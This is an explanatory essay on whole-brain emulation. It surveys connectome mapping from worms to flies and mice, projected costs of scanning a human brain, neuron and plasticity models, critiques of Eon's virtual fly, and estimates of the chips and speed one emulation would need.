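The first connectome, of the roundworm *C. elegans*, came out in 1986. Researchers combined images from several worms and traced about 300 neurons by hand, which took over ten years. Connectomes of nine more worms followed. The first complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, from a female, appeared in 2024.

In September 2026, researchers in the same field published a map of the male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* reports 166,700 neurons, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes the map as the largest so far.

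| Tissue | Neurons | Published | State of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, whole nervous system | about 300 | 1986 | Complete |
| Female fruit fly, brain | about 140,000 | 2024 | Complete |
| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | 2026 | Complete |
| Human cortex, about 1 mm³ | about 16,000 | 2024 | 104 neurons proofread at release |
| Mouse visual cortex, 1 mm³ | about 120,000 | 2025 | About 1,700 neurons fully proofread |

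The cubic millimetre of human cortex is less than a millionth of a brain. Imaging it took one microscope 326 days and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. The mouse sample is about 0.2% of a mouse brain. In both samples, software has outlined nearly everything but people have checked very little of the result, so neither is a finished connectome, unlike the fly maps.

The larval zebrafish, with about 100,000 neurons, may be the next animal to have its whole brain mapped. Researchers recorded the activity of 70,000 neurons in one fish while it performed tasks, and then scanned the same fish's brain with an electron microscope. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons gave 2026 as the expected date for the finished map. In September, Google Research still described its fish and mouse work as ongoing. The US National Institutes of Health is funding work to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain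 by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a whole one by 2033.

The fly maps show that the method works on a complete brain with well over 100,000 neurons. They are weaker evidence about mammals, whose neurons are larger and branch more. A fruit fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes to proofread, but a difficult one from a mouse can take 40 hours.

### What a mouse would cost

The research charity Wellcome published a detailed projection for a mouse connectome in 2023. According to a summary by Schons, who led the State of Brain Emulation project, the whole project could take 17 years. Imaging would take twenty electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. Human proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, or $100–300 for each of the 70 million neurons, so imaging would be only a few per cent of the total cost. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* puts the labour at about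 100,000 person-years and recommends a mouse connectome as a goal for the following 10 to 15 years.

By 2026 Schons thought a mouse connectome might take about five years and $100 million. The new estimate is based on expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and automated tracing.

*A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) predicts that expansion microscopy will match the speed and resolution of electron microscopy at a tenth of the cost.

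Protein barcodes make neurons easier to tell apart. Viruses carry genes into the living brain, and each neuron then makes a random combination of marker proteins, which appear as colours under the microscope. Eighteen markers, each present or absent, give 2^18, or 262,144, possible combinations. If a fibre disappears at a damaged spot and another with the same barcode emerges on the far side, software can join them without tracing every nanometre between them. Payne's organisation, the non-profit E11 Bio, has tested this on part of a mouse's hippocampus, a region involved in memory.

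Automated tracing reduces the checking that people have to do. Google's PATHFINDER was trained on the shapes of thousands of verified neurons, and it rejects joins that would produce an implausible shape. On high-quality electron microscope images, it made proofreading 84 times as fast. If the same gain held for a whole mouse brain, Wellcome's estimate of 100,000 person-years of proofreading would fall to about 1,200.

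The fall from billions of dollars to $100 million is plausible but untested. Barcodes and PATHFINDER save the same labour, so their savings do not multiply. Researchers have imaged whole mouse brains with expansion microscopy, but too coarsely to trace all the wiring, and nobody has yet produced a mammalian connectome with any of the three techniques. Payne's organisation develops the barcodes whose prospects Payne describes. Later in the same essay, Schons puts a first mouse connectome higher, in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and later ones in the tens of millions. The New York Times (2025) reported that mapping a whole mouse brain would take decades or centuries with the methods then in use. The $100 million estimate therefore depends on new methods working at about five hundred times the largest volume that anyone has densely mapped in a mouse.

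Barcoding a human brain would also require gene therapy throughout the brain before death, because neurons must be alive to make the marker proteins. A good virus injected into the bloodstream currently reaches 5–20% of an animal's brain cells. A human brain would also need more distinct barcodes. With 25 markers, which give about 34 million combinations, some 10 million neurons would still share a barcode with a neuron they connect to.

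### From a mouse to a human

A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's and 2,400 times the volume. One microscope can scan only a limited amount of tissue in a year, so the microscope-year is the natural unit for comparing methods. Every figure in this table is a projection.

| Method | Microscope-years for one human brain | What researchers have done so far |
|---|---|---|
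| Electron microscope with 91 beams | 190,000 | Imaged 1 mm³ of human cortex with a 61-beam model |
| Expansion microscopy at LICONN's speed | 890,000 | Traced neurons in about 0.001 mm³ of mouse brain |
| 24-fold expansion with a fast light-sheet microscope | 373,000 | Tested the expansion and the microscope separately |
| Expansion with the ExA-SPIM microscope | 16,000 | Imaged whole expanded mouse brains, but too coarsely to trace all the wiring |
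| 4.5-fold expansion, imaged and dissolved layer by layer | 11,400 | Imaged part of a mouse brain at 2-fold expansion |

A light-sheet microscope illuminates a thin plane of tissue and photographs the whole plane at once, so expansion microscopy could become much faster than LICONN has been so far. The memo's estimate of 16,000 microscope-years assumes tissue prepared as in LICONN and imaged with ExA-SPIM, a very fast light-sheet microscope from the Allen Institute. On that basis, a one-year scan would require 16,000 microscopes, with parts costing $1–2 billion, and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers.

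Collins and colleagues left ExA-SPIM out of their comparison because its voxels are too large. Even with 24-fold expansion, each voxel would cover about 42 by 42 by 104 nanometres of the original tissue, while tracing needs something closer to 13 by 13 by 46. Reaching that resolution would require expanding the brain about 77-fold, nearly twice what recent protocols achieve. ExA-SPIM can image 50 cubic centimetres of expanded tissue a day, so one microscope would take about 30,000 years to image a brain expanded that much. The memo's figure could still be right if someone builds sharper optics that are just as fast, or if barcodes make coarser images good enough.

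The lowest figure in the table is also hypothetical. It is based on a microscope that images the top layer of a gel, dissolves that layer with ultraviolet light and moves on to the next. Its developers imaged a mouse's olfactory bulb, the part that processes smell, in ten days. But they had expanded it only twofold, and some of the synapses and finer branches were impossible to reconstruct. Collins and colleagues assume that 4.5-fold expansion would solve this, and they include the extra volume in their estimate.

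The cost depends heavily on the method. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that a human scan would take about 30,000 electron microscopes ten years. At $4 million each, the price of the machine that imaged the human sample, they would cost $120 billion. The dissolving-gel method would need about 1,140 microscopes over the same period. At $300,000 each, they would cost around $340 million. The first estimate is about 350 times the second, and the difference depends almost entirely on whether the gel method, which nobody has tried at full scale, will work.

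Schons instead extrapolates from the mouse, multiplying by a thousand to get about $100 billion for the first human connectome and tens of billions for each later one. These figures assume current equipment prices and software that does nearly all the proofreading. The second assumption is essential because reviewers of the human sample spent more than three and a half hours on each neuron they corrected. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or about 150 million years of full-time work, and an 84-fold improvement would still leave nearly two million years. AI might remove this obstacle, but cutting, swelling and imaging the tissue would still be physical work.

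Storing the data is easier. At 10 nanometres and two bytes per voxel, a scan of a whole human brain would produce about 2.4 zettabytes, around a seventh of all the digital storage that existed in 2025. Software can already compress such images 128-fold without spoiling the tracing, which would reduce the total to about 19 exabytes (an exabyte is a thousand petabytes). Only a few large companies could store that today, but a well-funded project could build the capacity.

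Collins and colleagues guess that a human brain scan by expansion microscopy might be feasible in 25 to 50 years, and think a scan by electron microscopy is unlikely for a very long time. In his model, Sandberg allowed about ten years of serious research for human scanning. Wellcome's timetable for a mouse brain is at least that long, so scanning may be the limiting technology more often than Sandberg's model suggested.

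### Large projects and few templates

If a human scan costs tens of billions of dollars, outsiders will probably see it coming. Zanichelli and colleagues compare the scanning site to a modern chip factory, with thousands of microscopes running in parallel. The memo estimates that the world makes a few hundred research light-sheet and confocal microscopes a year, so an order for 16,000 would take up decades of current output. The team would also have to practise on mice and probably monkeys. This supports the claim that the transition would be gradual, because governments would have years to notice the preparations.

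There would be less warning if the cheaper methods worked, because a thousand or so microscopes could fit in one large building. A team could also use fewer and scan for decades, since fixed tissue keeps. A finished scan is also a poor guide to when an emulation will run. If neuroscientists do not yet know how to turn it into a working model, the scan could go unused for years until a breakthrough made it useful.

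Expensive scans would also mean few templates. If each scan after the first cost $20 billion, spending $200 billion would add only ten people to the stock of templates. Spread over a thousand copies, the cost of one scan adds $20 million to each, but over a million copies it adds only $20,000. Storing another copy would cost far less than a new scan. The memo puts the wiring information worth keeping at a few petabytes, and at the 2023 price of about $11 per terabyte, disks for three petabytes cost $33,000. A company that wanted another engineer would copy one it already had, unless a new person's skills were worth billions of dollars more.

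Scarcity is most likely in the early years, when employers would be deciding which people to copy, because scans could later become much cheaper. Payne suggests that mouse connectomes after the first might cost as little as $10 million. Scaled up a thousandfold for a human brain, that is still $10 billion. But if cheaper microscopes and full automation brought the price of a human scan down to $10 million, the same $200 billion would pay for 20,000 templates.

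The first human emulation might not be based on any one person. Schons expects early emulations to be generic, because modellers will have to combine data from many people to fill the gaps. The first worm map also combined data from several animals. This works well in simple creatures. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *Whole brain connectome of fruit fly is most complex brain ever mapped* reports that fly wiring is highly consistent from one animal to the next, but Zanichelli and colleagues expect human brains to differ much more. A composite would be as easy to copy as an emulation of one person, but employers could not judge its character from a real person's life.

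## Would a complete wiring map be enough to make a working mind?

Turning a connectome into a running model requires adding rules for how each neuron responds to its inputs and how the connections change with experience. In the fruit fly, very simple assumptions about how neurons respond predict some reflexes well. But nobody has worked out the rules for how connections change in any whole brain, and an emulation without them could not learn.

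### A neuron as an equation

The leaky integrate-and-fire model is one of the simplest models of a neuron that produces spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which most neurons signal. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, applied it to 127,400 neurons in the brain of an adult fruit fly. For each neuron *i* the computer tracks a voltage, v, and the input currently arriving from other neurons, g:

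dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V_rest)) / T

dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ

gᵢ increases by wⱼᵢ each time neuron *j* fires

V_rest is the voltage of an undisturbed neuron, −52 millivolts. The term (vᵢ − V_rest) is the leak, which pulls the voltage back to rest, and T (20 milliseconds) sets how fast the voltage returns. Input pushes the voltage away from rest and fades over a time τ of 5 milliseconds. If enough input arrives before its effect leaks away, the voltage reaches −45 millivolts and the neuron fires. The voltage then returns to −52 millivolts, and input has no effect for 2.2 milliseconds.

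The connectome enters through w, the strength of the connection from *j* to *i*:

wⱼᵢ = number of synapses from *j* to *i* × (+1 or −1) × 0.275 millivolts

The sign is positive if neuron *j* excites its targets and negative if it inhibits them. By these equations, a resting neuron would fire only if about 160 excitatory synapses acted on it at the same moment.

The wiring map supplies only the number of synapses. Software used the appearance of each neuron's synapses in electron microscope images to predict whether the neuron excites or inhibits others. The other constants, which are the same for every neuron, came from earlier experiments and models. Shiu and colleagues tuned only the 0.275 millivolts per synapse, choosing a value that made one motor neuron respond at a realistic rate to a taste of sugar.

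Real neurons are not points. They have branches, and the effect of an input depends on where it lands and what else is happening nearby. A multi-compartment model therefore cuts the neuron into short segments and gives each its own voltage. For segment *k*,

C dVₖ/dt = I_synapses − I_channels + (Vₖ₋₁ − Vₖ)/R + (Vₖ₊₁ − Vₖ)/R

C is the segment's capacity to store charge. One of the two currents flows through its synapses and the other through its ion channels. The last two terms are the current arriving from the neighbouring segments through a resistance R. Each type of ion channel needs further equations for how it opens and closes.

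This realism requires far more data. According to Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, a detailed model of a single neuron can easily have 50,000 free parameters. At that rate, a model of a human brain would have about four quadrillion. Modellers adjust these parameters until the model reproduces recordings from living neurons, but there are often too few recordings to determine them all. Several incompatible sets of values may then fit equally well, and a model that matches every recording so far can still fail in a new situation.

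### Forty years of the worm

Sceptics of emulation often bring up the roundworm *C. elegans*. Researchers published its wiring in 1986, and there is still no convincing digital worm.

The best attempt at a whole animal is BAAIWorm, a 2024 model described by Zanichelli and colleagues that links a simulated nervous system to a simulated body with 96 muscles. It includes 136 of the worm's 300 or so neurons, each divided into segments less than two micrometres long, with 14 types of ion channel. What the simulated worm senses affects how it moves, which in turn changes what it senses, and it zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real worm does. But the modellers checked only five representative neurons against electrical recordings and assigned parameters to the rest by grouping them with similar cells. They then used a computer to search for synapse properties that reproduced the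 activity seen in real worms. The model is therefore good evidence that the worm's wiring can be tuned to crawl towards food, but it only weakly supports the idea that the wiring determines how the worm crawls.

*A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) presents a narrower model of about 15 neurons that control crawling, driven by input from more than 100 others. With its parameters constrained by whole-brain recordings, the model reproduces the worm's seemingly random switches between crawling forwards and backwards.

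In the most direct test of the wiring map so far, *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) switched on individual neurons with light and recorded which others responded, without using a model of behaviour. For 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head, they measured whether the signal excited or inhibited the receiving neuron, how strong it was and how long it took. The results differed from predictions based on anatomy. Using mutant worms, they traced part of the difference to signals that travel outside synapses.

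Many of those signals are neuropeptides, small molecules that one neuron releases and any cell with the right receptor can detect, even if no synapse joins them. The worm makes more than 300 of them. No simulation of the worm includes them, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, although some of the peptides act within seconds. Their role is a serious objection to the idea that a wiring map is enough, but a less serious objection to emulation itself, because researchers can map these signals too. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* presents a draft map of this "wireless" network, based on the worm's anatomy, the genes active in each cell and tests of which peptides bind to which receptors.

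The worm is also a worse test case than its small size suggests. Many of its neurons send graded signals instead of spikes. Its head swings by almost twice its own width every second while it crawls, and Schons reports that no current algorithm can follow every twist of the body. The best recordings capture about half its neurons, and fewer than a third when the worm moves freely. So modellers have had a nearly complete map for four decades, but only partial recordings of the activity they need to go with it. Up to half of the synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age and sex, and nobody knows how much that matters to a simulation.

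### Predicting a fly's reflexes

A cruder model has done better in the fruit fly. Shiu and colleagues simulated the fly's neurons without a body or any training. They made the sugar-sensing neurons fire and tracked the response downstream, especially in MN9, a motor neuron that helps a fly extend its proboscis to eat. MN9 fired, as it does in a real fly. In total, 45 neurons responded to a weak sugar signal and 455 to a strong one.

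This result depended on the fly's actual wiring. Sugar activated MN9 in every simulation with the true connection strengths, but in only one out of 100 when the team shuffled them at random.

The team then tested the model's predictions on living flies, using light to switch on each of 106 types of neuron from the feeding region of the brain. The model had predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and ten of them did. It had predicted that the other 95 would have no effect, but four of them had one. The model was therefore right about 95% of the types, but predicting "no effect" every time would have scored 87%, because most neurons in the region don't affect the proboscis. The model was right on 91% of all 164 predictions that the team could check, and on 84% of those outside this screen.

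The more impressive successes were predictions that nobody would have made by looking at the map. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae both form many synapses, 103 and 78, with a neuron that triggers grooming. The model predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly, and recordings from real flies confirmed this. The model also correctly predicted that a class of taste neurons would discourage feeding, although researchers had thought these neurons promoted attraction.

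The model's failures show which missing details matter. In the model, a neuron with no input never fires, so inhibiting it has no effect, whereas real neurons often fire spontaneously. This probably explains why the model missed a type of inhibitory neuron that triggers feeding in real flies. It also missed a neuron called Usnea, which appears to work through neuropeptides. Changing the strength of every synapse by 30% made little difference, and accuracy stayed at 85% or more. Whether a synapse excites or inhibits mattered far more. Glutamate can do either in a fly's brain, but Shiu and colleagues had assumed that it always inhibits. When they assumed that it excites instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, and the screen's false alarm rate rose from 1% to 16%.

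For emulation, this is encouraging evidence about short reflexes with well-mapped inputs and outputs. Each simulated trial lasted one second.

### Eon's fly with a body

In March 2026, Michael Andregg of Eon Systems, where Philip Shiu is head of engineering, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. A video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean dust off its antennae and then eating. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), Andregg claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for it but did not describe any measurement. Two days later the company published a technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which contains no accuracy figure. The number probably comes from the 2024 model, a simulation with no body, which got 91% of its predictions about neurons and reflexes right. Nobody has published a measurement of how closely the virtual fly's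 behaviour matches a real fly's.

According to the technical account, Eon joined the 2024 brain model to an existing model of the fly's visual system and to NeuroMechFly, a virtual body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the brain model calculates a response, and a few of its output neurons control the body. One pair of neuron types controls turning, another controls forward speed, and MN9 controls feeding. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon's engineers set by hand how strongly each selected neuron affects the body, and separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The visual model runs but hardly affects behaviour.

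Much of what looks lifelike in the video therefore comes from the controllers. Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, made this point with a "digital sphinx". Her team connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus thinks almost any random network attached to the body in Eon's way might produce a walking fly, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Shiu partly agreed, saying Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

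The criticism applies to the walking more than to the decisions about when to stop, groom or eat, which do pass through the fly's wiring. But Eon also chose which neurons would trigger which actions, using what biologists already knew about them. A useful control would put a shuffled connectome into the same body with the same controllers. If that fly also found the food and cleaned itself, the wiring would have contributed little.

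Eon's brain map also left out the nerve cord, which organises the fly's leg movements. Newer maps include it, and *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) describes a model that uses both parts without training. Models like this are a better test of how much behaviour the wiring can produce, because less of the behaviour can come from a trained controller.

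### Why the models cannot learn

In BAAIWorm, the 2024 fly and Eon's fly, the strengths of the connections between neurons never change. Andregg acknowledged that the virtual fly cannot form long-term memories. A human emulation built this way might follow a conversation for a few minutes, because activity circulating among neurons can hold information briefly. It would be more impaired than people with severe amnesia, who can still learn some new skills.

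Synapses change over several timescales. Some strengthen or weaken for a second or so after a burst of spikes. Others change over minutes or hours and stay changed. Over days and weeks neurons also grow new synapses and lose old ones. One well-studied rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, gives the change in a synapse's strength, Δw, from the time Δt between a spike in the sending neuron and a spike in the receiving one:

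Δw = A₊ × e^(−Δt/τ₊) if the sending neuron fires first

Δw = −A₋ × e^(−Δt/τ₋) if the receiving neuron fires first

A synapse that seems to have helped cause a spike gets stronger, and one whose signal arrived too late gets weaker. A₊ and A₋ set the size of the change, and the two τ values set how close together the spikes must be. Modellers can easily add this rule to the fly model, but it is hard to know whether the rule is correct, because researchers worked out such rules largely by stimulating neurons in artificial patterns, often in slices of tissue or in a dish. In a living brain, the change also depends on chemicals such as dopamine, on sleep, and on which genes are active and which proteins the cell is making.

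To find the rules by which synapses change, researchers would ideally observe a large number of synapses, record everything that happens to them for a week, and then observe them again. They can't do this across a whole brain, because a scan that shows every synapse kills the animal and so can't be repeated. Neurons in a dish are easier to watch, but they lack the rest of the brain.

Drugs and genes give some idea of how accurate the rules would have to be. Antidepressants such as fluoxetine change how people respond emotionally. Benzodiazepines and lack of sleep interfere with forming new memories. Researchers have linked small genetic differences, including a common variant of the gene COMT, to modest differences in how people think. These drugs and genes also affect how neurons signal from moment to moment, so they don't give a clean measurement of plasticity. But they do suggest that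 small molecular changes can alter what a person remembers and how they feel, even when the wiring is otherwise intact. People can lose a sizeable piece of brain to surgery and still talk and reason, so the brain's moment-to-moment working seems to tolerate crude errors better than its learning does.

The rules may at least be much the same in everyone. If most differences between people lie in their wiring, researchers would need to find the rules only once and could then apply them to every scanned brain. This is one reason a late breakthrough in neuroscience could make the transition sudden.

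### A worker with a slightly wrong rule

Suppose a company runs an emulation of an experienced chip designer, but the rule for strengthening synapses is slightly off. Nobody notices on the first morning, because the designer's knowledge is in the scanned wiring and the equations for individual neurons are good enough for the emulation to use it. If the rule strengthens synapses too little, the emulation will understand each meeting but forget most of it by the following week. If it strengthens them too much, passing worries and bad habits may become permanent.

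Small errors could also accumulate. If some synapses strengthened by an extra 0.1% each day and nothing corrected them, they would be 44% too strong after a year, or after about five weeks in an emulation running at ten times real time. Living brains have mechanisms that keep activity within limits, but an emulation would have them only if the modellers had reproduced them correctly. The emulation might remain recognisably the same person but become emotionally flatter, more anxious or worse at learning. It might also reach a state that no living brain could enter, in which case experience with humans would not help predict its behaviour.

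The company could restart the emulation from its original file every morning. That would be fine for tasks that fit into a day, but poor for research, which depends on months of accumulated understanding. An emulation route to superintelligence needs research more than clerical work. Written notes would help, as they help people with memory problems, but they would not fully replace memory.

Testing would also be difficult, because a destructive scan leaves no living template to compare with the emulation a year later. Developers could check that the emulation was sane and could learn, but not that it had learned what the template would have. Since every copy would run on the same rule, a fault that took a year to appear would appear in all of them.

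### How hopeful are neuroscientists?

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists about how brains store long-term memories. About 70% agreed that brains maintain these memories mainly through the pattern of connections and the strengths of synapses. They did not agree on which physical features, or what level of detail, would be critical. Their median estimate was about 40% for the chance that a preserved brain's structure contains enough information to build an emulation.

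That result gives some support to both sides. If memories are mainly in the synapses, a good enough scan could capture what a person knows, and 40% is high for an idea that many people regard as science fiction. But the question was about whether the information is there, and it could still be useless to somebody who didn't know how to read a synapse's strength from its appearance or what would later change that strength.

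Zanichelli and colleagues are optimistic about emulation but still describe current models as "severely data-constrained". Schons also blames a lack of data. Computers of the 1980s could already run a couple of thousand simple neurons, more than enough for a worm, so computing power cannot be the reason there is no good digital worm. Researchers at Fudan University have simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, but they had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan of the lead researcher's head.

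Direct recording may never supply the missing data for large brains. Schons reports that single-neuron recordings have covered about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish, 1 or 2% in mice and effectively none of it in humans. The largest recordings cover a million cells at about 20 measurements a second. Recording every neuron in a human brain at 200 measurements a second would take almost a million times that capacity. Schons thinks even recording a whole mouse brain may not happen until late this century, if at all.

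The proposed way around this is to work out, in small animals, how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behaviour, and then apply the answer to scans of larger brains. In the worm, that would mean stimulating each neuron in turn and recording the others. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* argues for running several kinds of experiment on the same worm and repeating this across many worms. Schons estimates that a well-validated emulation of an animal with under a million neurons could arrive in three to eight years, a mouse in the 2030s and a human by the late 2040s, but says the human could take 20 to 50 years longer. These dates are for generic brains, without any particular person's memories. The human date depends on inferring activity from structure, a step Schons calls speculative.

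### Training a model on brain activity instead

Another approach skips the wiring and trains an artificial network to predict what a brain will do next. In one worm study that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, networks trained on recordings from 284 worms could predict neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. The predictions improved steadily with more data, but predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

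Stanford University is attempting something similar with people. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) outlines ten series of experiments, each adding another area of mental life to a single predictive model. In the first, volunteers watch and listen to natural scenes, remember them and describe them. Researchers use a powerful MRI scanner to see where brain activity occurs and, in separate sessions, sensors that detect the brain's magnetic fields to see when it occurs. Data collection will take five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether the model is feasible and how useful it would be.

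These recordings are much too coarse for an emulation. According to Schons, one ordinary MRI measurement averages tens of thousands of neurons over one to three seconds. Countless arrangements of synapses could produce the same average, so there is no reason to expect a network trained on it to reproduce the volunteer's arrangement. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists disagree about whether models that predict brain responses will even help explain how brains work.

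A model of this kind could still be valuable in medicine, for instance to try out treatments. Copies of it might predict a volunteer's responses to familiar scenes very well, but an employer would have little reason to expect them to keep the volunteer's skills, memories or loyalties in situations the training had not covered. A chatbot trained on somebody's diary has the same weakness, though the model would be trained on richer data.

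## How much computing would one emulation need, and how fast could it think?

On 2026 hardware, a detailed emulation of one human brain would need tens of thousands of AI chips, cost roughly $40,000 an hour and think at about human speed. These figures could be off by several times even if the chosen level of detail is right, and by much more if it is wrong. Of the three, the price matters most to whether the transition would be gradual.

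### What each level of detail costs

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing an emulation needs by multiplying the number of parts in the model, the operations needed to update each part, and the updates per second. (An operation is one addition or multiplication.) At level 5 on their scale, where the model includes ion channels and membrane voltages, they divided the brain into 10^15 compartments, roughly one per synapse. Updating each compartment 10,000 times a second, at 1,000 operations per update, takes 10^22 operations a second.

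| Model of a human brain | Operations per second | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3: average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 terabytes |
| Level 4: spiking neurons | 10^18 | 8 petabytes |
| Level 5: ion channels and voltages | 10^22 | 10 petabytes |
| Level 6: small molecules | 10^25 | 1 exabyte |
| Level 7: proteins | 10^26 | 10 exabytes |
| Level 10: single molecules | 10^43 | 310 million exabytes |
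| 2025 report | about 10^19 | 1–3 petabytes |

The last row comes from Zanichelli and colleagues. Their more detailed model has five compartments per neuron and synapses that briefly strengthen or weaken after use. It belongs near level 5, but needs only about 1/700 of the computing that Sandberg and Bostrom estimated for that level. Most of the gap comes from the synapses. The 2025 calculation uses eight operations per synapse per update, where Sandberg and Bostrom allowed 1,000, and it assumes 170 trillion synapses instead of 1,000 trillion.

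Simulating a body and surroundings would add very little to the computing needed. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a body would take about a hundred trillion operations a second, and convincing sights, sounds and textures several hundred trillion.

People discussing AI often cite a much lower figure. In a 2020 study for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. Ten AI chips of the time, at $10,000 each, could supply that. But his estimate allows for any method of doing the brain's work, given the right software, which he warned might be very hard to create. An emulation has to use the brain's own method, however wasteful. A neuron-by-neuron model of a person multiplying two numbers would fill a data centre, even though a pocket calculator can do the same sum with almost no computing.

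Some old price estimates look very low for the same reason. Grace (2015) calculated that running a brain would cost about $3 an hour, using an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec that converts to about 3 × 10^13 operations a second. That would be the price of running a program as capable as a brain, if one existed.

### One emulation on today's chips

The 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition roughly estimates what the 2025 report's more detailed model would cost to run. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote most of the appendices that contain these estimates.

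Updating every neuron and synapse 10,000 times a second takes 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second, 98% of them for synapses. The fastest circuits in Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, multiply large, dense tables of numbers, which is most of the computation in a language model. A brain model is too sparse and irregular to use those circuits. The chip's ordinary circuits perform 6.7 × 10^13 operations a second, so the emulation would need about 209,000 chips for the arithmetic. It would need nine million to read the synapse data, because each chip reads 3 terabytes a second and the emulation would require 27 exabytes a second.

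Nearly all of this work is unnecessary. A typical neuron in the cortex fires only one to five times a second, so no spike has reached a given synapse at well over 99.9% of updates. The memo's design therefore updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. Between spikes, the synapse's state decays along a known curve, so the computer can work out the total decay in a single calculation. This takes about 100 operations per spike, compared with 80,000 a second for constant updating. Neurons still need an update every 0.1 milliseconds, and they now account for most of the computing. In the memo's central case, the total falls about 25-fold.

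Sandberg and Bostrom doubted that simulating a brain from spike to spike would reduce the computing needed. If a neuron has 10,000 synapses and each receives one spike a second, a spike reaches the neuron every 0.1 milliseconds on average, so jumping from one spike to the next covers no more time than an ordinary time step. This is a good argument about neurons, but the memo's saving comes from ignoring silent synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues expect too much when they predict savings of several orders of magnitude for their detailed model. If neurons make up 2% of the computing load and still need constant updating, the total can't fall more than about fiftyfold.

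After these savings, about 5,000 chips could do the computing, but they would not have enough memory to hold the model. The computer has to store the state of every synapse, including silent ones, and the memo estimates that this would take 3–5 petabytes, including the extra data needed for learning. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. The memo concludes that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips, with a central estimate of 20,000. At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour.

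### Checking the price

The central figure is probably too low. With some numbers stored less precisely, the memo's total is about 3.5 petabytes, which would fill about 44,000 H100s. Its figure of 20,000 assumes that modellers can delete the weakest synapses, and nearly half the data with them, but nobody has shown that a detailed brain model would still work after that. Without the deletions, the price is about $80,000 an hour.

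The 2025 report's 1–3 petabytes would fill the memory of 12,500 to 37,500 H100 chips, and neither model in that report can form lasting memories. Schons estimates that a human-scale model made of the simplest possible neurons would need 20,000 chips, so 20,000 is an optimistic figure for a detailed model that also learns.

Current software also uses memory less efficiently than the memo assumes. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that builds very large networks of simple neurons on GPUs, the type of chip most used for AI. In the main runs, each 64-gigabyte chip held 2.5 billion synapses. At that density, a human brain's 170 trillion synapses would need about 67,000 chips.

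These estimates run from 10,000 to 67,000 chips, so the price is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of a hundred if five compartments per neuron are enough. If an emulation had to track small molecules, it would need an exabyte of memory, about 300 times the memo's figure.

Memory has also grown much more slowly than processing speed. Zanichelli and colleagues found that processing speed rose about 42,400-fold between Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 and El Capitan, an American supercomputer of 2024, while memory rose 540-fold. El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, enough for a single emulation that can learn.

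### Why it would think at about human speed

A brain model advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time. In each step, every chip works out what its neurons do and sends any spikes to the other chips. All the chips have to finish before the next step can begin. They have 100 microseconds per step if the model runs in real time, and 10 microseconds if it runs at ten times that speed.

In the memo's design, each of the 20,000 chips handles 4.3 million neurons and takes about 11 microseconds to update them. That rules out running at ten times real time, where each step would last only 10 microseconds. At five times, which the memo gives as the approximate limit, a step lasts 20 microseconds, leaving about nine for synapses and communication. More chips would shorten the calculation but raise the cost, and network delays would soon become the obstacle. At a hundred times real time,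 a step would last one microsecond, but *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a message takes 1.07 microseconds to make a single hop on the Chinese supercomputer LineShine.

Even five times real time looks optimistic, because this calculation leaves out memory traffic. When a spike reaches a synapse, a chip has to read and rewrite about 64 bytes. At one spike per synapse per second, 170 trillion synapses generate about 11 petabytes of traffic a second. Ideally, 20,000 H100s could move 60 petabytes a second, but by the memo's estimate, scattered reads like these would achieve only 10–30% of that. The emulation would then run at 0.6 to 1.7 times real time, or up to about three times if modellers could delete half the synapses.

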